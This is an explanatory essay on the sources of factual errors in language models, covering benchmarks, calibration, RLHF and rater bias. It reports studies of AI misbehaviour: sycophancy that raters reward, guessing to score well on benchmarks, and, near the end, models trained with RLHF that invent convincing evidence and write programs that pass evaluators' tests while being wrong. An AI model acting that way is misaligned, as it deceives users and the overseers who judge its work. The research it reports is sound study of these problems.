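Scale should do more to reduce errors in mathematics, since most problems have no single wrong answer that people agree on. But in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues forecast that scale alone would not be enough there either. Their MATH dataset contains 12,500 high-school competition problems, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. Each has a worked solution and a final answer in a fixed format, so a program can mark the answers.

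In "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset", language models solved between 3.0% and 6.9% of the problems. On a sample of 20, a university student who disliked mathematics solved 40% in an hour, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 90%. Accuracy rose so slowly with model size that, if the trend continued, a model would need about 10^35 parameters to reach 40%.

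Their results for GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, lead to that same figure. Accuracy rose from 5.4% at 0.1 billion parameters to 6.9% at 1.5 billion, or about 1.3 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, gaining the remaining 33 points to reach 40% would take about 26 more tenfold increases, which gives roughly 10^35 parameters.

Models passed 40% within about a year. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, solved 8.8% of the test problems. Google then trained it further on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. The resulting model, Minerva, solved 33.6% with one attempt per problem, and 50.3% when the researchers took its most common answer from many attempts. Hendrycks and colleagues had expected that reaching 40% would require about 10^23 times as many parameters.

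Yet the trend for size alone held up rather well. Extending the line through the GPT-2 results gives about 10% for a model as large as PaLM, close to the 8.8% PaLM achieved, although the two teams tested their models differently. Most of the later gain came from mathematical text and from combining many attempts. There were already signs in the 2021 results that mathematical text helped, since the smallest GPT-2, after training on 23 gigabytes of exercises, nearly matched a version of GPT-3 that was 130 times larger and had not seen them.

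Hendrycks and colleagues also concluded that progress would need new algorithms, and they were partly right. The models they tested did worse when they wrote out a solution before answering, but Minerva and its successors, which were stronger, depended on doing so. A linear extrapolation from scores near 5% could not have predicted this change. By 2023, Lightman and colleagues could solve 78% of a sample of the test problems by using a reward model to choose among many attempts.

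### Facts that the text states only once

Some errors remain because the training text lacks the information needed to avoid them. Kalai and colleagues derive a minimum rate for such errors by comparing writing a statement with judging one. Suppose a test contains equal numbers of valid statements, drawn from the kind of text the model learns, and errors, drawn at random from all plausible false statements. Any language model can take this test. It accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors, and otherwise rejects it. The researchers prove that

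error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − V/E − δ.

V is the number of valid statements, which is usually far smaller than E. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's output made up of statements above the threshold and the share of real text made up of the same statements.

The proof adds up two kinds of misjudgement. Each error the model accepts has a probability above the threshold of 1/E, so the model will write these errors at least as often as their share of all errors. If the model rejects some valid statements, part of the probability of real text lies below the threshold, and a calibrated model must place the same amount there. Valid statements below the threshold can account for at most V/E, so the rest goes to errors. The factor of 2 appears because each kind of statement makes up half of the test.

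In an invented example, users ask equally often about the birthdays of ten people, and the training text contains only eight of those birthdays. For the other two people, the model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the true ones. It misjudges 2 of the 10 valid statements and none of the errors, which gives it a judging error rate of 10%. With "I don't know" as a second valid answer, V/E is 2/364. The bound is then 0.2 − 0.0055, or about 19.5%, and the model's actual error rate is 0.2 × 364/365, or about 19.9%.

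A model could avoid all these errors by answering "I don't know" for the two missing people. Its miscalibration would then be 0.2, the bound would drop below zero, and the inequality would still hold. But pretraining discourages this because it raises the model's loss. If the model assigned 90% probability to "I don't know" and spread the other 10% over the dates, its loss on a new sentence stating one of these birthdays would rise from 5.9 to 8.2.

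In an earlier proof, Kalai and Vempala used the facts that a corpus states only once to estimate those it lacks. In the new version of the theorem, the minimum error rate is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, minus the terms above and a correction for chance, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of examples. The correction matters for small corpora. If 20% of the examples state a fact that appears only once, the guaranteed minimum is about 8% with a million examples and about 19% with a billion. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated learner whose error rate comes close to this minimum, so the minimum could not be raised much.

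A larger corpus will therefore reduce such errors for any fixed set of facts, because it repeats more of those facts. But it also introduces new people, places and events that it mentions only once. The overall error rate falls only if facts are repeated faster than new ones appear, which the theorem does not guarantee.

Other errors come from weak models, and better models can avoid them. Kalai and colleagues give the example of trigram models from the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the previous two. After "completely out of", such a model can't predict whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow, because the pronoun that determines this is too far back. If both are equally common, the model will be wrong at least half the time. Models that use the whole sentence as context no longer make this mistake.

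### Why models guess instead of admitting ignorance

The theorem concerns base models. Later training can teach a model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the field's tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, including the hardest MATH problems, grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth uses a scale on which "I don't know" may score lower than a reasonable answer containing invented facts. On a right-or-wrong test, a model that is 30% sure of an answer has an expected score of 0.3 points if it guesses and zero if it abstains. Developers who compete on such tests will therefore favour models that guess.

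They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, a model loses 9 points for a wrong answer. A model that is 60% sure then expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 9, or −3 points, from answering, and should abstain. A model that is 95% sure expects 0.95 − 0.05 × 9, or 0.5 points, and should answer. The researchers want to add such thresholds to the benchmarks that developers already compete on, because a separate test of honesty would have little influence by comparison.

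This argument establishes an incentive to guess, but neither it nor the survey of benchmarks shows how much of the guessing would disappear if developers changed the scoring. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that they treat each answer as right, wrong or an abstention, although a biography can contain one small slip or twenty serious ones. They also note that a search engine does not remove the incentive to guess when the search finds nothing.

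The theorem does not cover popular misconceptions. Confidence thresholds would not remove them either, because thresholds work only if the model has low confidence in its false answers. A model that has learned a misconception from almost every source in its training data may be more than 90% confident in it, and would then answer wrongly even if a wrong answer lost 9 points.

Missing knowledge doesn't account for every invented answer either. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave models a description of a scientist that fitted two candidates, then added a fact that ruled one out. Across eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models without web access, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. Many errors occurred even when the model correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts. In a second test, on everyday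 decisions, error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. One of their examples is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed.

Hu and colleagues attribute such errors to frequency, since text usually pairs short distances with walking. More text of the same kind would preserve that imbalance. Their mathematical argument is weaker than their experiments because it assumes that the details of a question do not shift the model's preference between the two candidate answers, which is close to assuming the conclusion. The experiments show that models fail to apply facts they can state, but not that particular patterns in a corpus cause these failures.

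### Mistakes that different models share

When two language models both answer a question wrongly, they often choose the same wrong answer, so taking the majority answer from several models removes fewer errors than it would if each model had its own. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this overlap using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. The first, Helm, covered 71 models and 14,042 questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, whereas choosing at random among the wrong options would give 33%. The second, run by Hugging Face, covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with nine wrong options. The rate was 42%, against about 13% by chance.

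Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even across different companies and architectures. This is a problem for automatic grading, because a model used as a grader marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake, and so overrates models less accurate than itself.

Shared training text is a natural explanation, but the study did not examine the models' training text. Exam writers choose wrong options to be tempting, which would draw independent models towards the same ones. Mistakes in the answer key would have a similar effect, because two good models would agree on the right answer and be marked as sharing an error. Such cases would make up a larger share of the errors of accurate models, which make few real ones. The tests may therefore account for part of the rise in shared errors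 with accuracy.

In November 2026, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, examined 15 models with publicly available parameters, from 1.7 billion to 405 billion, on five sets of true and false claims. They measured false agreement, in which two models both accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

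false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

Two models that each accept 20% of false claims would both accept the same 4% if their errors were independent, but 9.8% if their errors had a correlation of 0.36. In this example, making the models more accurate helps more than making their errors less correlated. Cutting both error rates to 10% at the original correlation lowers the shared figure to 4.2%, while reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers it only to 8.2%.

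Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs of models using probes, which are simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity instead of its written answer. They measured false agreement, the share of false claims that both models accept as true. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Probes did reduce false agreement compared with written answers, from 13.3% to 9.1%, because they were more accurate, though their errors were at least as correlated as those in the written answers.

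Agreement between models can be poor evidence of truth. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted in writing were false. Asking a model about opposite claims can expose some of these errors, even if the questioner doesn't know the answers. A model that accepts both "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72" must be wrong about one of them. But a widely held misconception would lead both models to consistently accept only the false claim, and this check can't distinguish them from models that are right.

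### What a lower pretraining loss measures

The pretraining losses OpenAI published in November 2026 show that base models are still getting better at predicting their text, and are improving faster than before. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the loss on OpenAI's own code as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Taking exp(−loss) gives a typical probability for the correct next token, which was 37% for GPT-3.5, 40% for GPT-4 and 47% at a loss of 0.76.

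Cotra and Denain, who work at the AI evaluation organisation METR, found the sevenfold acceleration by fitting two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Mowshowitz cautions that the sample of code is small, and that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for this. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the bend in the curve is an artefact of the measurement, which Mowshowitz thinks possible but unlikely. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published in December, gives the corresponding curve for Anthropic's models, in which loss also falls over time.

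OpenAI measured the acceleration on code, so it is better evidence about reasoning than about misconceptions. Raschka observes that loss measures how well a model predicts tokens rather than how well it performs tasks, but that it has tracked perceived usefulness remarkably well. However, Kaplan points out that loss describes a model before reinforcement learning, which teaches it to be honest, among other things. Two models with the same pretraining loss can therefore differ greatly in how often they tell users the truth.

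Even a falling loss on text full of misconceptions would not show that a model had become more truthful. The average loss has two parts:

average loss = entropy of the text + KL(text ‖ model).

A language model's training loss has two parts. The first is the text's entropy, the unpredictability that remains even for a perfect predictor. The second is the distance between the text's probabilities and the model's, which better training reduces. When that distance reaches zero, the model repeats each falsehood exactly as often as the text does in the same context.

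Improving a model can still change where its falsehoods appear. Suppose half of the passages about some question come from reference works, where 90% of answers are true, and half come from forums, where 90% repeat a misconception. A weak model that can't tell the sources apart assigns each answer a probability of 50%, for a loss of 0.69. A stronger model recognises the source and assigns 90% to the answer most common there, which cuts its loss to 0.33. Both models assert the misconception in half of the passages overall, but the stronger model does so in 10% of reference-work passages and 90% of forum passages.

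Such a model's answer depends on which kind of text the user's question resembles. The largest GPT-3 already showed some of this sensitivity on TruthfulQA, where 11% of its answers were both true and informative with a prompt that encouraged falsehoods, and 21% were with one that encouraged truthfulness. Models with lower loss should be better at distinguishing reliable contexts from unreliable ones, but they still need a prompt or further training to make them answer as a reliable source would.

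## Did human feedback make answers truer?

OpenAI's comparison of InstructGPT with GPT-3 was an early test of whether human feedback makes a model answer more truthfully. InstructGPT is GPT-3 with further training, so any difference between versions of the same size comes from that training.

### InstructGPT against GPT-3

Ouyang and colleagues recruited their labellers through Upwork and Scale AI. They screened the labellers for sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups and for skill at spotting harmful text, neither of which concerns factual knowledge.

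The labellers preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples that helped it follow instructions. A second group of labellers, who had not taken the screening test or produced any training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. This is strong evidence that the feedback made answers more useful. It is weak evidence that it made them truer, because labellers preferred even the smallest InstructGPT, which is unlikely to contain more factual knowledge than a model over 100 times its size.

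The team measured truthfulness separately, in two ways. In the first, labellers marked invented content in tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only information from the supplied text. They found it in 41% of GPT-3's answers and 21% of InstructGPT's. Raters can check a summary against the supplied text, so their feedback should be good at penalising this kind of error. The result doesn't show whether InstructGPT was more accurate about the world when it answered without a supplied text.

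The second measure was TruthfulQA. The paper's introduction reports that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers "about twice as often" as GPT-3, while the results section calls the improvement "small but significant". In the original tests by Lin and colleagues, 18% of the full-sized GPT-3's answers were both truthful and informative, so doubling that would give 36%, still far below the human score. The gain was a couple of points smaller on questions that had not been selected to defeat GPT-3. The smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size.

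When the prompt told the models to reply "I have no comment" if unsure, InstructGPT tended to give truthful but uninformative answers, while GPT-3 more often stated falsehoods confidently.

### GPT-4 before and after RLHF

GPT-4's average on multiple-choice exams hardly changed with RLHF, and the *GPT-4 Technical Report* concludes that its exam ability comes mainly from pretraining. On TruthfulQA, however, the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, while the model after RLHF was far better. It rejected the saying that you can't teach an old dog new tricks. But when asked for the surname of a guitarist called Elvis who was the son of an actor, it still chose Presley instead of Perkins.

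One would expect this pattern if RLHF mostly changed which of its available answers the model gives. However, OpenAI did not check whether its RLHF data contained TruthfulQA questions, although it thought the dataset was too small to be likely to include any particular one. It also published almost nothing about how it built its training data, so outsiders can't tell how much attention raters paid to truth. GPT-4 scored 19 points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's internal tests of factual accuracy, but the two models differ in pretraining as well as feedback, so the gain can't be credited to feedback alone.

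RLHF made GPT-4's calibration worse. OpenAI tested this on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, by comparing the probability the model gave to each option with how often that option was correct. The two matched closely for the base model but much less closely for the post-trained model.

The formula for the ideal RLHF solution shows how calibration can get worse while accuracy stays the same. Suppose the base model gives its top answer a probability of 70% on each of many questions, and these answers are right 70% of the time. The reward model scores the top answer 1 point above the alternatives, whether or not it is right. If training multiplies the odds of the top answer by 7.39, as in the earlier examples, its probability rises to 95%, but it is still right only 70% of the time.

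### Models that became less truthful

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, found that four small open models became less truthful after training on human preferences. The models were Llama-7B and three Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. The training data was a public Anthropic dataset of about 100,000 pairs of replies, in which people had chosen the more helpful or less harmful reply. They first fine-tuned each model on the chosen replies, then trained it on the comparisons with either proximal policy optimisation or DPO. Accuracy fell by 25% on average when the models had to pick the right answer to each TruthfulQA question from four or five options. Most of the fall came from the first step, supervised fine-tuning.

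The 25% fall is probably relative, such as from 40% to 30%. Guessing would score 20% to 25%, so small models had little room to lose 25 points, and the researchers wrote in a chart caption that truthfulness "slightly decreases". The test also required a model to repeat one of the options, which the base models did on 92% to 100% of questions. If the fine-tuned models did so less often, part of the fall would reflect the format of their answers.

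Several differences could explain why these models became less truthful while the larger InstructGPT models and GPT-4 became more so. OpenAI began fine-tuning with answers that people had written for that purpose. A language model wrote the replies in the Anthropic dataset, and a rater preferred each one to a single alternative. The better of two replies can still be false, and fine-tuning on it trains the model to imitate it, just as pretraining trains the model to imitate text.

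The raters also had different tasks. OpenAI gave its labellers detailed instructions and asked them to consider truthfulness, though helpfulness came first. The Anthropic dataset covers general helpfulness and harmlessness. In line with this, the same training reduced the share of immoral actions that the four models failed to recognise from 57% to about 39%. But it also increased their agreement with stereotypes by an average of 150%. Li and colleagues suspect that the dataset rewards agreeing with the user, known as sycophancy.

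Model size may matter too, since the smallest InstructGPT also lost some truthfulness. A small model may not have learned the true answer well enough for feedback to bring it out. Li and colleagues expected larger models to behave like theirs, but GPT-4's gain in truthfulness is evidence against this. Li and colleagues also estimated how much each training example contributed to the changes. For the largest Pythia model, a few examples accounted for most of the effect of supervised fine-tuning on truthfulness, so removing such examples might prevent some of the harm.

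Training without any human raters can do similar damage. In *CARE-RFT*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter model on whether its final answers were correct, both with and without the usual penalty for departing from the base model. The table gives scores as proportions, and the base model's scores are calculated from the changes they report. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy on TruthfulQA, where confidence is the share of ten sampled answers that agree with the most common one.

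| Model | MATH | TruthfulQA | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| Trained without the penalty | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Trained with the penalty | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.13 |

The researchers blame the coarseness of the reward, which raises or lowers the probability of every token in an answer together. Faulty steps therefore become more likely when the final answer happens to be right, and sound steps become less likely when it is wrong. Training only on wrong answers did the most damage, cutting the TruthfulQA score to 0.31. The researchers propose a modified penalty that is limited when training makes a rewarded answer more likely but stays strong when training makes other text less likely. They report that it keeps the full gain in reasoning and restores the base model's calibration. If so, a developer can avoid much of the damage by controlling how training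 departs from the base model, whether people or programs supply the reward.

### Fewer evasions and more wrong answers

A truthfulness score can hide a change in how often a model declines to answer. For this reason, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024; not the group behind *LIMA*) sorted answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. They tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on additions, anagrams, questions about the location and size of cities, science questions, and practical tasks such as reformatting data. They put each question in 15 wordings and scored about 4.2 million answers by computer. They also rated each question's difficulty by the share of people expected to fail it.

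Larger and fine-tuned models gave more correct answers. They also gave more incorrect ones, because they avoided far fewer questions. Suppose an early model answers 30 of 100 questions correctly and 30 wrongly, and avoids 40. A later model answers 55 correctly and 40 wrongly, and avoids 5. The later model is more accurate, but when it doesn't answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer 89% of the time instead of avoiding the question, compared with 43% for the early model. Users of the later model therefore get fewer warnings that it can't answer a question correctly.

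Zhou and colleagues found almost no range of difficulty, even among easy questions, in which users could safely rely on a model's answers. The main exception was GPT-4 on the easier science questions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty, and no LLaMA model got 60% of even the easiest questions right. The models were hardly more likely to decline hard questions than easy ones. The fine-tuned models were less sensitive to wording, but some sensitivity remained at every level of difficulty. Some wordings that worked well on hard questions produced more errors on easy ones.

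Human feedback did not cause all of this. When the early models avoided a question, they often produced text that didn't answer it rather than admitting ignorance. Explicit admissions became more common after fine-tuning, but not by enough to prevent an overall drop in avoidance. Scale also contributed, since the models without fine-tuning gave more wrong answers as they grew. Similarly, *From Loops to Oops* (2024) found that larger Pythia models invented more facts in biographies of little-known people, even when the prompt showed them how to abstain.

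The best evidence on fine-tuning comes from nine pairs of models, each with the same pretraining. But the six BLOOM pairs used supervised fine-tuning on many tasks, and only the three LLaMA pairs used RLHF. The drop in avoidance therefore reflects training models to respond to instructions as well as training them on preferences. Zhou and colleagues add that developers have usually penalised answers that sound uncertain, a choice that could be reversed.

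Outside experts raised other objections in Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024). Andreas Kaltenbrunner said that anagrams, additions and geographical puzzles are particularly hard for language models, and doubted that many people use them for such tasks. Josep Curto noted that the human participants were not experts. Pablo Haya said the article left out OpenAI's o1, which was trained to reason before answering, because the journal had received the article in June 2023, more than a year before publishing it. He tried some of the article's examples on o1-preview, which did much better than GPT-4.

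Zhou and colleagues replied with dozens of examples of similar failures in o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. Both sides relied on selected examples, which can't establish how often such failures occur.

Newer evidence suggests that models still sometimes get easy questions wrong. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, describes Humanity's First Exam, a Google DeepMind test of whether models get easy questions right every time. The leading model, from a competitor, scored 92.4%. The standard is strict, since a model with a 99.9% chance of answering a question correctly has only about a 90% chance of doing so a hundred times in a row.

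### Accuracy and abstention in current models

*AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of difficult factual questions from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, separates a model's knowledge from its tendency to guess. Its index is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, the same ratio as in the 89% and 43% example above.

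In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that even the best models scored slightly above 0 on the index. During 2026, it recorded a top score of 33, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and a later ranking put GPT-6 Astra first with 44. According to Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with 67. The table shows what percentage of four models' answers were right, wrong or declined. Percentages that were not published are calculated from the published figures, and every answer that was neither right nor wrong is counted as declined.

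| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | 62 | 26 | −6 |
| Grok 4 | 39 | 39 | 22 | 64 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81 | −10 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57 | 67 |

Claude Fable 5.2 gives far fewer wrong answers than GPT-5 did, mainly because it can answer more questions correctly. If it had guessed as readily as GPT-5, it would have been wrong on 17% of questions instead of 12% and would still have scored 62. When it can't answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer more than half the time.

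A low hallucination rate is not enough by itself either. In one 2026 ranking, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A model can score that low only by declining nearly every question it can't answer correctly, and it can do so even if it can answer only a few.

Models with equal knowledge can differ greatly in how often they decline. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described 38.8% of the test's subjects correctly. But Llama was wrong on 30% and Gemma on 59%, because Llama declined about 31% of the questions and Gemma under 3%. The drawback of caution is that more questions go unanswered, and GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of them.

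Larger models still sometimes invent answers more often than smaller ones. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked models about concepts that don't exist. In the Qwen 3 family, larger models were generally more reliable at declining to answer, up to 14 billion parameters, but the 32-billion-parameter version invented answers much more often. Llama 3 showed a similar jump at 70 billion parameters.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of human feedback. The models differ in pretraining, how long they reason and several kinds of post-training, and the rankings don't include the base models. The rankings show that accuracy has risen quickly and that abstention varies with how developers train a model, but not how much of either is due to human raters.

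### Penalising confident errors

Experiments that change only the reward give clearer evidence about abstention. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), the training reward follows the kind of scoring that Kalai and colleagues proposed for benchmarks. The model gets 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer, so it should answer only when its chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ). That threshold is 50% for λ = 1 and 99% for λ = 100, a value the paper suggests for medical diagnosis. Ordinary training on right and wrong answers corresponds to λ = 0.

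*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for abstaining and found that moderate rewards greatly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, especially in larger models. Feedback can therefore teach a model to decline to answer, and the developer can choose how cautious it becomes.

A fixed penalty is the same for a hesitant mistake as for a confident one. *CalibraRL* (2026) instead penalises an error more when the model assigned its answer a high probability. This cut average calibration error by 30.8% in tests with two models and three sets of questions, where the models could consult retrieved documents. A fixed penalty also trains a model for only one level of caution, so *Honesty over Accuracy* trained a separate model for each value of λ. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*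 (2026) trains a model to follow a stated confidence target, and reports competitive calibration with little loss of general ability.

Penalties for wrong answers can also stop a model from learning. With λ = 1, a model that is right on 20% of hard questions loses an average of 0.6 points each time it answers, so it soon learns to abstain. Once it abstains in every attempt, all its attempts earn 0 and the reward no longer favours any of them, even if further practice would have taught it the answers. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) proposes a fix for this kind of collapse.

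Most of this work uses questions with known answers, so that a program, rather than a human rater, can tell which answers to penalise.

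## What happens when the human raters are wrong

Programs can't check the answers to most questions people ask chatbots, so much of the training depends on what raters believe. Random slips by raters do limited harm. Suppose 80% of raters would choose a true answer over a misconception, but all raters press the wrong button one time in five. The true answer still wins 68% of comparisons. Its reward advantage on the Bradley–Terry scale shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75, so training moves the model towards the truth more slowly.

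If the raters make no slips but 60% of them believe the misconception, the misconception gets a lead of 0.41. With 100 comparisons, the truth has just under a 2% chance of winning a majority by luck, and with 10,000 it has practically none, because collecting more labels only gives a more precise estimate of the raters' mistaken preference.

Human raters make some errors independently and share others. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked 475 people to check 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini, using online research. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority of the five or six ratings per sentence was right 80.6% of the time. If the raters had erred independently and every sentence had been equally hard, a majority of five would have been right about 90% of the time. The raters evidently tended to misjudge the same sentences,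 although mistakes in the reference labels would have a similar effect.

### When training makes an error more common

Shapira and colleagues worked out when training on a reward makes a behaviour more common. Their main concern is sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. They start from the ideal solution described earlier, which multiplies each answer's base probability by a weight, exp(β × reward), where β is the optimisation pressure. Let g be 1 for answers that show the behaviour and 0 for the rest. Then

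change in the behaviour's rate = Cov(g, exp(β × reward)) / Z.

Cov is the covariance of g and the weight across the base model's answers. It is positive if answers that show the behaviour tend to have larger weights. Z is the average weight. The proof starts from the new rate, which is the average of g × weight, divided by Z. Subtracting the old rate, which is the average of g, leaves the covariance divided by Z.

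If p is the behaviour's original rate, m₁ the average weight of answers that show it and m₀ the average weight of the others, the change in the rate equals p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z. In the earlier example, the base model gave a misconception 70% of the time. With mistaken raters and β = 2, the misconception has a weight of 7.39, the other answers average 1.57, and Z is 5.64. The misconception's rate therefore rises by 22 points, to 92%. With good raters, the misconception has a weight of 1 and the other answers average 5.83, so the misconception becomes less common. Feedback reduces an error exactly when the covariance is negative, which means that m₁ is less than m₀.

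The factor p(1 − p) means that training has the most effect where the base model is evenly split between agreeing with the user and correcting them. If agreeing answers have a weight of 7.39 and correcting answers a weight of 1, a model that agrees with the user half the time will end up agreeing 88% of the time, while one that starts at 1% will reach only 7%. Mild training pressure toward agreement therefore does less harm where the base model already strongly favors the right answer.

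When β is small, the weight is close to 1 + β × reward, so a behaviour grows if the answers that show it have a higher average reward than those that don't. When β is large, a few answers with very high rewards can outweigh this average. Best-of-N sampling, in which a developer samples N answers and returns the one the reward model scores highest, has a similar effect without further training. As N grows, the result depends more on which behaviour is common among the top-scoring answers.

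### How raters' preferences enter the reward

Shapira and colleagues connect the reward to the raters' choices by considering pairs of answers, one that agrees with the user's false belief and one that corrects it. For each pair, they take the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer, then average over the base model's answers. If the Bradley–Terry formula fits the raters' choices exactly, this average equals the difference in mean reward between agreeing and correcting answers. The proof assumes that the developer knows the raters' exact probabilities, as if it had collected unlimited labels, so the bias comes from the preferences themselves and more data can't remove it.

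A second theorem covers the case where the formula fits imperfectly. The difference in mean reward is then at least the average log-odds minus ε/(δ(1 − δ)), where ε is the reward model's average error in predicting these choices and all the probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. If they lie between 10% and 90% and the average error is 2 percentage points, the subtracted term is 0.22. A uniform 60% preference for agreement has log-odds of 0.41, so it would still bias the reward.

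Agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still have a lower average reward than corrections, because rewards are log-odds and a few very unpopular answers can pull the average down. In an invented example, nine in ten agreeing answers are mildly flattering, and raters prefer them to a correction 60% of the time. The tenth is servile, and raters prefer it one time in a thousand. Agreement wins 54% of these comparisons, yet its average reward is 0.33 lower than correction's. If a model agrees half the time before training, very weak training pressure (β = 0.1) will make it agree very slightly less often. At β = 2 it will agree 67% of the time, because training will have eliminated the servile answers and favoured the mildly flattering ones.

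Raters can be biased without favouring either side of a dispute. They may reward answers that agree with the user, whichever side the user takes, so balancing a dataset between the two sides does not cancel the bias. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may like supportive answers or may share the user's misconception. They conjecture, but have not tested, that if shared misconceptions matter, labels should be more biased when the person who wrote the question also judges the answers.

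Researchers measured public reward models' bias toward agreeing with users. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken suggestion or a challenge to the model's first answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. For roughly 30–40% of the questions, the reward models gave agreeing answers the higher average score. When the researchers then picked the highest-scoring of N answers (best-of-N), sycophancy rose with N on those questions and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. The experiment shows that one reward model can correct some errors and worsen others, but the 30–40% is not the share of ordinary conversations in which training would increase sycophancy, because a model was instructed to write the answers.

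### More approval without more correct answers

Raters can also approve a wrong answer because they can't see the error. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether models learn to exploit this during training. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of similar size wrote programs for algorithmic problems. The researchers, unlike the evaluators, knew the right answers. Thirty-five people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to judge each argument. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases.

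The team trained the question-answering model on two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of arguments about such passages, and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. For programming, there were too few human judgements to train a reward model, so the team imitated the evaluators' habits by rewarding programs that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset.

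Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness hardly improved. In the table, the error rate is how often evaluators misjudged an answer. The false-approval rate is how often they accepted a wrong answer, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Error rate before → after (%) | False-approval rate before → after (%) |
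|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

With the specific reward model, evaluators did worse than chance. They worked no less hard after the model was trained. They still used the full three minutes on the questions, and they spent slightly longer on the programs. The trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for its wrong answers. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluator wrote. One of them passed all of its evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the dataset's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the dataset's.

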